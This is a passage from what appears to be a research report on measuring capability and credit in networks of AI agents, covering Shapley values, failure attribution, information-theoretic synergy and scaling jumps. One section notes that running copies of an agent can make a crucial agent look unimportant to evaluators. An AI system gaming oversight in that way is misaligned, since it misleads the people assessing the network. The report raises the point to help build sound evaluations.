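Sampling reduces the work of calculating Shapley values. The evaluator picks a random order, adds the agents one at a time, runs the task after each addition and records the change. As the evaluator repeats this with more orders, each agent's average change approaches its Shapley value. If every run is as unpredictable as a coin toss, about 200 orders are enough to estimate each agent's share of one task to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Ten agents would need about 2,000 runs, and 45 agents about 9,000. If agents used tokens at the same rate as those in Anthropic's search for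 software flaws, the 9,000 runs would take roughly 120 billion tokens.

Even an error of ten percentage points would be too large for a big group. If 45 agents split the credit for a task, their average share is about two points, so the error would hide most of the differences between them. Cutting the error to one point takes a hundred times as many runs.

Random orders can also miss a pair of agents that succeeds only when the others are absent. A random order of 45 agents has a 1 in 990 chance of starting with a particular pair, so 200 orders would probably never test that pair alone.

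### Difference rewards

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, have a similar problem. If every agent receives the whole group's score as its reward, the reward is a poor guide to whether that agent's own actions helped. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards to deal with this. Agent i's reward is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with i's actions replaced by a default),

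where z is everything the agents did and G is the group's score.

If the default is to do nothing, this method is the same as leave-one-out, and A and B both get zero. An evaluator can learn more by replacing C with a freely available model, which would show how much the group gains from C compared with what anyone could use instead. If the score barely falls, restricting access to C won't do much good. A default can also prevent artificial failures, such as an orchestrator waiting forever for a reply from a removed agent.

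### Finding the cause of a failure in a log

All of these methods require the evaluator to rerun or simulate the task with some agents missing. In a live network, the evaluator may have only a log of a single run. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can identify from such a log which agent was responsible for the result, mostly on failed runs.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the decisive error in each failure log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. In the paper's tests, language models reached at most 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the step where the error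 occurred.

By October 2026, accuracy was much higher. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that maps which steps in a log used information from earlier ones. EMFA traces the failure back through this map, also looks for agents stuck in a loop, and selects up to four suspect steps. A language model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models by simply asking them to find the error. The table shows results for the two parts of Who&When, one from a carefully designed system with long logs and the other from automatically assembled teams with shorter logs.

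| Method | Designed system: agent | Designed system: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Best recent model in each column (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 39.3% | 66.7% | 52.4% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best at naming the agent in both parts. Opus 4.8 was the best at finding the step in the long logs, and GPT-5.6 Terra was the best in the short ones. However, these models may not be better than EMFA. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with tests on 28 long and 63 short logs, about half of the benchmark. If they tested that many, 39.3% is 11 of the 28 long logs, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 58%.

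Some models may also hold more information about the error than they give in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a small model's internal activity. With Qwen 7B, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. Part of this difference may come from the classifier's training on labelled examples, which the model did not have.

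The logs limit what any method can find. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed, because the logs record what the agents wrote but not what they were responding to. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with fuller records. An AI investigator that could search these records identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and details of the system's setup, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Replaying parts of the runs raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3%. In all these tests, the investigator was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy with replay was 60.6% for agents and 27.6% for steps.

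Even with a perfect log, people can disagree about which agent is to blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is responsible because it made the earliest mistake that mattered. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. Correcting either mistake would have saved the run, so a developer would want to know about both.

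These benchmarks include only failures, but detecting a new capability means explaining successes. The correct attribution is harder to define for a success. If a ten-step job succeeds and any bad step would have ruined it, all ten steps were decisive. A model that is good at finding mistakes may therefore not help much to identify the agent that gave a group a new ability.

### Copies, restarts and shared files

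Copying an agent changes the division of credit even if the group can still do only the same tasks. Suppose C makes a copy of itself. Each version of C now has a Shapley value of 2, for a total of 4, down from C's original 16/3, while A and B rise to 3 each. Leave-one-out gives all four agents zero. An owner could therefore make a crucial agent look unimportant by running a copy of it.

One remedy is to treat all copies of a model as one member. Then A and B together get 6 and C gets 4, no matter how many copies of each are running. This works less well once the copies are no longer interchangeable.

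Agents can also affect a result after they have stopped running. Suppose an agent finds a password, saves it in a shared file and shuts down. Leaving that agent out of the next run won't change the result if the file is still there, but could make the whole job fail if the file is gone. The evaluator should test the agent and its files separately. If an agent is restarted, its name in the log may refer to two versions with different memories, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count them as one member.

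Tomašev and colleagues propose measures that would at least make the members easier to track. Every agent in a market would have a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner, including agents that other agents helped to create. Tamper-proof records would let overseers trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it. An evaluator could use the same records to reconstruct what each agent passed to whom, but would still need reruns to learn which contributions were necessary.

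### Human help and the CRISPR-like discovery

Shapley values divide the whole score among the members on the evaluator's list. These agents get the credit even if someone outside the list gave a decisive hint or the answer was already in a model's training data. People dispute whether either of these happened in Anthropic's enzyme search, in which some 950 Claude agents found a system with CRISPR-like repeats.

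The search started from one prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens, according to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026). They narrowed roughly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, compared them with known families, searched the literature and submitted the find for human review. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite transcripts of the agents' sessions as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the sequence directly.

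Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, questions how independent the agents were. He had kept unpublished work on these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more plausible that human direction and earlier knowledge mattered more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

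Other scientists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts" and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit because they had taken a broad instruction and used their own judgement about what mattered in the data.

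The transcripts are good evidence of which agent noticed the repeats, but they can't establish how much people contributed. People had already chosen to search reverse transcriptases and built the software that ran the agents, which may have made the discovery much more likely even if nobody intervened afterwards. A single run also doesn't show how important the successful agent was, since another agent might have noticed the same repeats an hour later.

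To help separate these explanations, Anthropic could repeat the search with broader prompts written by people who aren't molecular biologists. If the agents still found the repeats, expert direction would seem less important. Testing for prior knowledge is harder. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), other researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022, so the clearest test would use a capable model trained only on data from before then.

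Even if Mestre made the discovery first, the agents could still have made it independently. For measuring capability, whether they did so matters more than who was first. If the model had already learned about the repeats from someone's research, the search would be much weaker evidence that the same network could find something nobody had seen before.

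## Measuring synergy with information theory

Measuring each agent's contribution takes many runs, because the evaluator also has to test smaller groups. Information theory may offer a way to check whether agents are working together without those extra runs. The evaluator takes an ordinary log of the whole group and calculates whether the agents' combined behaviour carries synergy, meaning information that no single agent's behaviour carries.

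### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If Y can take several values, each with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information, which Krakauer and colleagues used to identify individuals, is the entropy of Y minus what remains once someone knows X:

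I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X).

If a friend sees a fair coin land and always reports it correctly, the report carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend is right 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are completely unrelated, whereas ordinary correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

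Mutual information gives the total that two sources reveal about a target, but not how they share it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the total into four parts, a method now known as partial information decomposition:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is redundant information, which either source gives alone. U₁ is unique to the first source, U₂ is unique to the second, and S is synergistic information, which requires both. The first source alone therefore gives R + U₁, and the second alone gives R + U₂.

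Suppose the target Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees one coin still has a 50% chance of guessing Y, so each coin alone gives 0 bits of information about Y, while both together give 1 bit. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, and the whole bit is synergy. Two agents would be in a similar position if one had an encrypted message and the other had the key.

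Now suppose Y is a fair coin flip and both sources are copies of it. Each source alone gives 1 bit about Y, and the two together also give 1 bit. The second copy adds nothing to the first, so the whole bit is redundant.

Most cases are less clear. Suppose an action goes ahead only if two agents both approve it, and each approves at random half the time. Each agent's decision alone gives 0.31 bits about whether the action goes ahead, and the two decisions together give 0.81 bits. These figures give three equations in four unknowns, so the evaluator also needs a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. That makes 0.31 bits redundant and leaves 0.5 bits of synergy.

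### Predicting the group's own future

In these examples, the target is a separate fact. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) instead use the system's own future as the target. They call a feature of the whole system emergent if it helps predict what the system will do next in a way that no single part does.

One example is a row of random bits that changes at every step. The number of ones usually stays even if it was even, and odd if it was odd. If this happens 90% of the time, knowing whether the current number is even gives 0.53 bits of information about whether the next number will be even. No single bit in the current row helps predict whether the next number will be even, and the whole row doesn't help predict any single bit in the next row.

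For larger systems, they propose a simpler score:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)].

V is a signal that describes the whole group, V′ is the same signal one step later, and X₁ to Xₙ are the current states of the parts. A score above zero is enough to show emergence in their sense, but a score below zero is inconclusive.

To calculate Ψ from a log of agent actions, an evaluator sorts each agent's actions into a few categories, such as "high" and "low", and computes a group signal from them, such as the total. The evaluator then counts how often each value of the signal follows each earlier value, and how often it follows each action by each agent. The evaluator estimates probabilities from these counts and puts them into the formula. If the signal provides 0.53 bits of information about its own next value, and each of ten agents' actions provides 0.02 bits about that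 value, Ψ is 0.33 bits.

The group signal must depend only on the parts in the log. If agents share a codebase and the evaluator uses its length as the signal, the current length will predict the later length because files persist. Ψ could then be high even if the agents never coordinated. To avoid this, the evaluator has to count the codebase as one of the parts, just as a shared store often belongs inside the system boundary.

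### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl applied these ideas to language models in October 2025. In the experiment, each agent in a group chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

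The game is hard because a sensible strategy for one agent fails if everyone uses it. If ten agents always choose the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten. Suppose the target is 87. Ten guesses of 8 are too low and ten guesses of 9 are too high, so the group can alternate between them forever. The group would win if seven agents guessed 9 and three guessed 8, but identical agents have no obvious way to decide who guesses which number.

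Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to keep halving the range of possible guesses. The second added a persona for each agent, with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

Riedl recorded whether each agent's guess was above or below an equal share of the target, and used the group's error as the group signal. Riedl also calculated two measures besides Ψ. A pair test estimated how much synergistic information two agents' current guesses gave about their next guesses, and Riedl took the median over all 45 pairs. A three-agent test estimated how well the guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error, and whether all three predicted it better than the best two of them.

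Agents that respond to the same feedback can look coordinated even if each ignores the others, so the study needed controls. Riedl swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes stable roles, and shuffled the order of rounds in short blocks, which breaks longer patterns over time. Riedl also removed a linear trend from each agent's guesses and compared the groups with simulated agents that only halved the range.

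### What the agents did when told to think about the others

After Riedl corrected Ψ for bias, its average was above zero under all three prompts, and a test that pooled all 600 groups was highly significant. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, no more than would be expected by chance if none had synergy. Ψ therefore gave evidence of synergy across the whole collection of groups but could not show whether a particular group had it, which is what an evaluator assessing a single network needs to know.

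The pair test was more sensitive, and about 32% of groups passed it. The share was lowest, at 18%, among groups whose agents were told to think about the others. When Riedl divided guesses into three categories instead of two, the conclusion depended on the control. The table shows p-values, the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no synergy.

| Control for the pair test | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
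|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each agent's linear trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Compare with agents that only halve the range | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl gives more weight to the second control because it removes behaviour that needs no coordination. That is reasonable, but the strong evidence for synergy under the first two prompts then disappears. A p-value of 0.025 is also fairly weak evidence with three conditions to test.

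The three-agent test gave a clearer result. After Riedl corrected for bias and trends, three agents' guesses gave almost no information about the group's next error under the plain and persona prompts, but they became clearly informative when agents were told to think about the others. However, three agents' guesses were no more informative than those of the best pair, so the instruction seems to have aligned the agents without creating information available only from all three together. More groups also developed lasting differences between agents, such as some consistently guessing high. Personas increased these differences, and the instruction to think about the others increased them further.

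Even so, how often groups won did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so Riedl looked at which groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups did better when they had both (an interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl interprets redundancy as a sign of alignment on the same goal, and synergy as a sign of complementary roles. In the example with a target of 87, the agents all need to bring the total close to the target, but they also need to choose different numbers.

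Riedl measured synergy and redundancy only in the first ten rounds because groups that win stop playing, and losing groups would otherwise have more time to develop synergy. About 23% of the games ended before the tenth round, so Riedl gave more weight to similar games that lasted longer. The result is plausible, but it comes from one kind of game and depends on that weighting. Riedl also estimated that the instruction to think about others raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with an interval from about 0 to 7.

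Riedl repeated the game with four other models. Three of them, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, won between 51% and 75% of the time, depending on the prompt. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14% of the time. The instruction to think about others did not reliably help. Compared with personas alone, it lowered the success rate from 71% to 58% for Qwen3 and raised it only from 59% to 61% for Llama 70B. Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning in circles, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because it did not account for changes in the other agents' guesses.

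A group would not beat a single agent at this game, and Riedl did not set out to show that it would. An agent that could set the whole total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The groups may have had synergy, but the game gives a group no advantage over a single agent.

### The case for a common definition of emergence

A year later, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the whole field should use this approach. They say researchers describe many different effects as "synergy" or "emergence", so nobody can compare their claims or properly dispute them. They propose counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

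Riedl and Rosas also argue that the same definition of synergy works at several scales. Inside language models, researchers have found more synergy between components in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Removing the most synergistic components also harms performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. At a larger scale, people working with an AI system can do better on questions that the system couldn't solve alone. Riedl and Rosas see these results and the guessing game as examples of one phenomenon.

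Riedl and Rosas accept that researchers will often use simpler measures, but point out that these can confuse synergy with redundancy. The two coin examples support this point, because the sources give 1 bit in total in both, but the bit is all synergy in one and all redundancy in the other. O-information, a summary that is easier to calculate, estimates the balance between redundancy and synergy. Riedl and Rosas regard it as a useful approximation, but a balance near zero could mean that a group has a lot of both or neither.

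Other researchers already study interactions among many parts with different mathematics, such as networks whose links can join more than two members. Riedl and Rosas reply that those methods describe which parts interact, whereas theirs also describes what kind of information results. They also consider the objection that language models, groups of agents and human teams work too differently to belong in one theory. They call this an empirical question and list predictions that could turn out false.

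These replies are a good defence of the vocabulary but a less persuasive defence of the numbers, because Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which target to use, how far ahead to predict or how to define redundancy. They ask researchers to state these choices and try alternatives.

Their definition also doesn't suit capability testing well. If an AI system's hint helps a person remember a fact, Riedl and Rosas count the result as synergy because the person's answers alone did not reveal that knowledge. An evaluator would call this elicitation, since a better question might have produced the same answer without the AI system.

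### Rival definitions of redundancy

Two agents that never interact can have a high synergy score under Williams and Beer's original definition. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1 at random at the start of a run and repeats that choice at every step. The target is the pair's next choices. Each agent's current choice gives 1 bit about the target, and together they give 2 bits. Under the definition, 1 bit is redundant because both agents give the same amount of information about every outcome, even though each agent's choice is informative only about its own next choice. This leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, where one would expect 1 unique bit from each agent and no synergy.

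Harder, Salge and Polani objected to this kind of result and, in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), proposed another definition, under which the two agents have no redundancy and no synergy.

The disagreement matters for Riedl's experiment because the pair test has the same form and uses Williams and Beer's definition. Riedl also tried a second definition, in which redundancy is the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions, but it gives the same wrong answer for the two stubborn agents. Removing a linear trend from each agent's record would catch agents as simple as these, but might not catch those with more complicated habits.

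There may never be a definition that satisfies everyone. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that no definition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, renaming the outcomes changes nothing, and the information about a target with two components equals the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known. Any two are compatible, so researchers have to choose which one to give up.

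Definitions of synergy can disagree even in the simple case of two agents who must both approve an action. Williams and Beer's definition gives 0.5 bits of synergy, while a method that Riedl and Rosas describe gives 0.31. The second method measures how much someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either agent's decision. Definitions often give broadly similar results in practice, but here an alarm set at 0.4 bits would go off under the first definition and not under the second.

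### Short logs and large groups

A short log makes unrelated agents look related. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the log contains only two steps. A quarter of the time, both agents will change their choice between the steps. The formula then gives one bit of mutual information, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits when the true value is zero. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) shows the same upward bias in 5,000 simulations of a system with no information.

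The bias shrinks as the log gets longer but grows with the number of possible joint states. Two agents with two possible actions each have four joint states, and ten agents have 1,024. A log of a few dozen steps is too short to show how often most of those states occur, let alone what follows them. Statistical corrections help, although they can overshoot. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) reports that its correction sometimes produced negative amounts of information, which then needed another adjustment.

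A full decomposition also quickly becomes impractical, because it has a separate part for every way in which groups of sources can share information.

| Number of agents | Parts in the full decomposition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |

Testing only pairs of agents takes much less computation than testing every possible group. Anthropic's enzyme search, with 950 agents, would require about 450,000 pair tests. But these tests can miss synergy that requires three agents, such as when a password is split among them so that any two pieces together give no information about it.

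Ψ takes even less computation, since each additional agent adds only one term, but it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it. If ten agents are exact copies and each gives the same 1 bit about a one-bit group signal, Ψ is 1 − 10, or −9 bits. Such a large negative number could easily hide real synergy, which is a serious problem for networks that run many copies of one model.

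*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding back the information that the formula subtracts too many times. For the ten copies, the corrected score is zero, as it should be. For schools of ten fish, the paper's simplest correction raised the average score from about zero to 0.98 bits. That test used about 10,000 observations of each school, far more than most agent logs would contain.

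The correction can prevent misses, but it depends on how redundancy is defined and can also create false alarms. Sas and colleagues defined it as the smallest contribution from any part. With that definition, if the group signal is the pair of choices made by the two stubborn agents, the correction raises Ψ from zero, which is correct, to 1 bit, which is a false alarm.

### Synergy without capability

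The two stubborn agents can also get a high score without any correction. Suppose the group signal is whether their choices match. Neither agent changes its choice, so whether they match at one step determines whether they match at the next. Either agent's choice alone gives no information about whether they match. Across many runs, Ψ is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued signal, even though the agents neither interact nor accomplish anything.

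A useful network can also have no synergy. Forty-five agents that each find different software flaws could be dangerous together even if each contributes only unique information. A router that crosses a capability threshold with no collective gain may lack synergy too.

Using success as the target helps, but a synergy score could then fall as a network becomes more capable, because the agents can't give more information about success than there is uncertainty about it. That uncertainty is 1 bit if the network succeeds on half its tasks, only 0.08 bits if it succeeds on 99%, and zero if it always succeeds.

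### Turning a synergy score into a capability estimate

To estimate capability, an evaluator would need to measure synergy with respect to results on a defined set of tasks, scored by someone outside the group, instead of the group's own future. The evaluator would also need to report the success rate on each task, because a network that reliably succeeds and one that reliably fails can both have a synergy score of zero. Comparing the network with a single agent on the same total budget would then show whether working as a group improved the results.

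The evaluator would also have to intervene, because Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in a log isn't enough to establish what caused it. One possible test is to replace an agent's messages with messages from a different run, while keeping its tools and computing budget the same. If the synergy score and the success rate both fall, the messages probably mattered. If only the synergy score falls, the coordination was real but not useful for that task.

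Finally, someone would have to calibrate the score by measuring synergy and success in many networks, with different models, sizes and tasks, and fitting a curve that predicts success from synergy. The evaluator could then test the curve on new networks and check whether synergy improves a forecast that already includes the members' individual scores and the size of the group. Riedl's finding that synergy and redundancy together predict success is a first step, but it covers one kind of game and groups of one size.

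Calibrating a synergy score requires many of the group tests that the score was supposed to avoid. This would be worthwhile if synergy rose before success did, because evaluators could then use it to choose which networks to test next. Riedl measured synergy in the first ten rounds partly to separate it from the eventual result. The same approach could show whether early synergy in a larger network predicts abilities that the network doesn't yet have.

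## Whether capability grows smoothly or jumps as networks grow

An evaluator can extrapolate from small groups to large ones only if capability keeps following the same curve. If it grows smoothly, tests on small groups give some warning before a large group reaches a capability threshold. If it jumps, every test the evaluator can run might show almost no sign of the capability, and a slightly larger or better connected network could cross the threshold. Researchers debated a similar question about single models a few years ago.

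### The dispute over single models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plotted models' test scores against their training computation. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3's scores stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply once the model had 13 billion parameters. Flat scores could mislead people about what larger models would be able to do. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and suggested that its design might be the reason. A later model, PaLM, beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much computation.

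Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. If the scorer gives credit only when every part of an answer is correct, the expected score roughly follows the chain formula, which makes steady progress look sudden. The table shows a ten-step task, assuming the steps fail independently.

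| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

At 60% accuracy per step, an evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would more likely than not see no successes. Drawing a straight line through the last column's values at 60% and 70% gives about 7% at 90%, but the true figure is 35%. An evaluator who had tracked the accuracy of each step could have forecast this correctly.

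Schaeffer and colleagues found that two scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most likely. When they counted how many digits GPT-3 got wrong in arithmetic problems, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models did slightly better than chance.

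*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth scores measure the wrong thing, because a model can give the correct options more probability without getting better at telling them from the incorrect ones. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists tasks that it says still show jumps under other scores, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

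For a capability threshold, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. An attack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do no harm, so the jump from 11% to 35% in the table is a real change in danger even though nothing sudden happened inside the system. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is most useful for predicting such jumps. An evaluator could measure how often each step or handoff succeeds as a network grows, as well as how often the network completes the whole task. This requires knowing the steps, and the agents might find a route with fewer or easier ones.

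### Shapes of growth in groups

The simplest shape is saturation, in which each extra agent adds less than the one before. The formula for repeated attempts gives this shape, and *Maestro* (2025) reports roughly the same for groups working on reasoning problems. Accuracy levelled off at about four agents and then fell slightly, because the additional answers were mostly redundant and made it harder to pick out the right one.

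Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, found an S-shaped curve. They arranged GPT-3.5 agents in networks of 1 to 64 positions and put a further agent on each link to criticise the work that passed along it, so their largest network had over a thousand agents. Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and levelled off at around a hundred agents. They described it with a logistic function of the number of positions n:

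f(n) = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ.

Here δ is the starting level, γ is the total gain, α sets where the steep part comes, and β sets how steep it is. Qian and colleagues suggest that larger networks did better because their critics raised rarer points. The agents discussed about a dozen different issues in networks of up to eight positions and several dozen in larger ones.

A logistic curve is smooth, but an evaluator who sees only its beginning can't tell where it will level off. Suppose δ is zero and β is 2. One network could eventually reach 100% and be halfway there at 20 positions, while another could reach only 25% and be halfway there at 10. Both score about 1% with two positions. With four, they score 3.8% and 3.4%, a difference few tests could detect. With a hundred, they score 96% and 25%.

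Groups can also get worse as they grow. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions in turn. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generally did worse in groups. With models about ten times as large, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the group grew. Larger groups also give each agent more discussion to read, so Li and colleagues added neutral filler to keep the length the same for every group. Accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight.

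The evidence for that peak is weak, because each figure comes from only 17 questions asked three times. The group of four gave 37 correct answers out of 51 and the group of eight gave 33. The evidence that adding agents hurts performance is stronger in logical reasoning, where Llama 3.1 70B's score fell 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. In Anthropic's test with 10 to 80 agents, coordination also got harder as the group grew, though less so for newer models. The best group size in any of these studies is therefore a poor guide to the best size for current models.

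### A critical level of communication

A phase transition is a sharp change in a system's overall behaviour when some quantity passes a critical value. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived one for teams of agents that search for a hidden answer. The quantity here is the communication degree, the number of other agents with which each agent can exchange results.

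Suppose a team of agents is looking for the combination of four settings that makes a program crash. Each agent keeps a list of partial combinations that might be right. In every round, it tests one, tells its contacts the result, and deletes the candidates ruled out by the results it has seen. It then extends each remaining candidate in several ways by adding another setting. These extensions multiply the wrong candidates, and shared test results remove them, much as an epidemic grows with new infections and shrinks with recoveries. If all the wrong candidates disappear, they can't come back, so the system has entered what physicists call an absorbing state, which is a state it can't leave.

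On average, each wrong candidate in round t leaves

rₜ = b(1 − mqₜ)ᵈ

wrong candidates in the next round. Here b is the number of ways an agent extends each candidate, m is the number of tests per agent per round, d is the communication degree, and qₜ is the chance that one reported result rules out a given wrong candidate. The critical degree is the value of d at which growth and deletion balance over the whole search. When mqₜ is small, this happens when

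(T − 1) ln b = dm(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁), with the sum running up to round T − 1,

where T is the number of parts in the full answer.

In the crash example, the parts recombine freely, so refuting one setting removes every candidate that contains it. If there are |L| possible parts and a candidate in round t has t of them, qₜ is about t/|L|. The sum is then T(T − 1)/(2|L|), and the critical degree is

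d꜀ ≈ 2|L| ln b / (mT).

With 16 possible parts, two extensions per candidate, one test per round and an answer of four parts, this is about 5.5. Without communication, the wrong candidates would multiply eightfold over the three rounds of extension. With three contacts per agent they multiply by about 2.4, and with eight they shrink to about a third of their original number. (These figures leave out the candidates that each agent refutes for itself.)

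The number of agents does not appear in the formula. A hundred agents with three contacts each would stay below the critical degree of 5.5. But in a team where everyone can communicate with everyone else, each new member adds to everyone's contacts, and the team would pass the critical degree when the seventh agent joined and each agent had six contacts. Because the formula averages over many agents, it would be only a rough guide for a team this small, but it shows how a jump that depends on connections could look as if it were caused by the number of agents.

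### Why some searches have no such transition

Zheng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of search, according to how much one refuted candidate reveals about the others.

| Kind of search | Example | What a refutation rules out | Critical communication degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Guessing a password | Only that guess | None |
| Chain | Following pointers that each reveal the next | Only an option at the current step | None |
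| Hierarchical | Narrowing a fault down to one component | One branch of the search | Rises as the search gets deeper |
| Factorizable | Finding a faulty combination of settings | Every candidate with the refuted part | Falls as the answer gets longer |

When agents search for a password, a wrong guess doesn't create new guesses to check, so they don't need to communicate to keep the search from growing. Sharing results only prevents them from trying the same password twice. Capability therefore improves steadily with the number of agents. With 1,000 possible passwords and one guess per agent per round, 100 coordinated agents need at most ten rounds and 200 need at most five.

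A chain of steps that must be done in order sets a sharp minimum on the time a task takes. If a search takes ten experiments in strict order and a team can do one per round, every team can finish in ten rounds but no sooner, however many contacts its members have.

Hierarchical searches have a critical degree, but a team may have too few agents to reach it. As the search deepens, agents spread over more branches and their results become less relevant to one another. With ten options at each level, the formula for this case gives a critical degree of about 62 contacts per agent for a four-level search and 145 for an eight-level search. A team of 40 agents cannot reach either number, since each agent has only 39 possible contacts.

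To judge whether a dangerous capability could appear suddenly, an evaluator should therefore ask what kind of search the task involves. In this theory, an attack that requires working out which combination of weaknesses opens a system could have a sudden transition as communication between agents changes, but an attack that requires only guessing a password could not.

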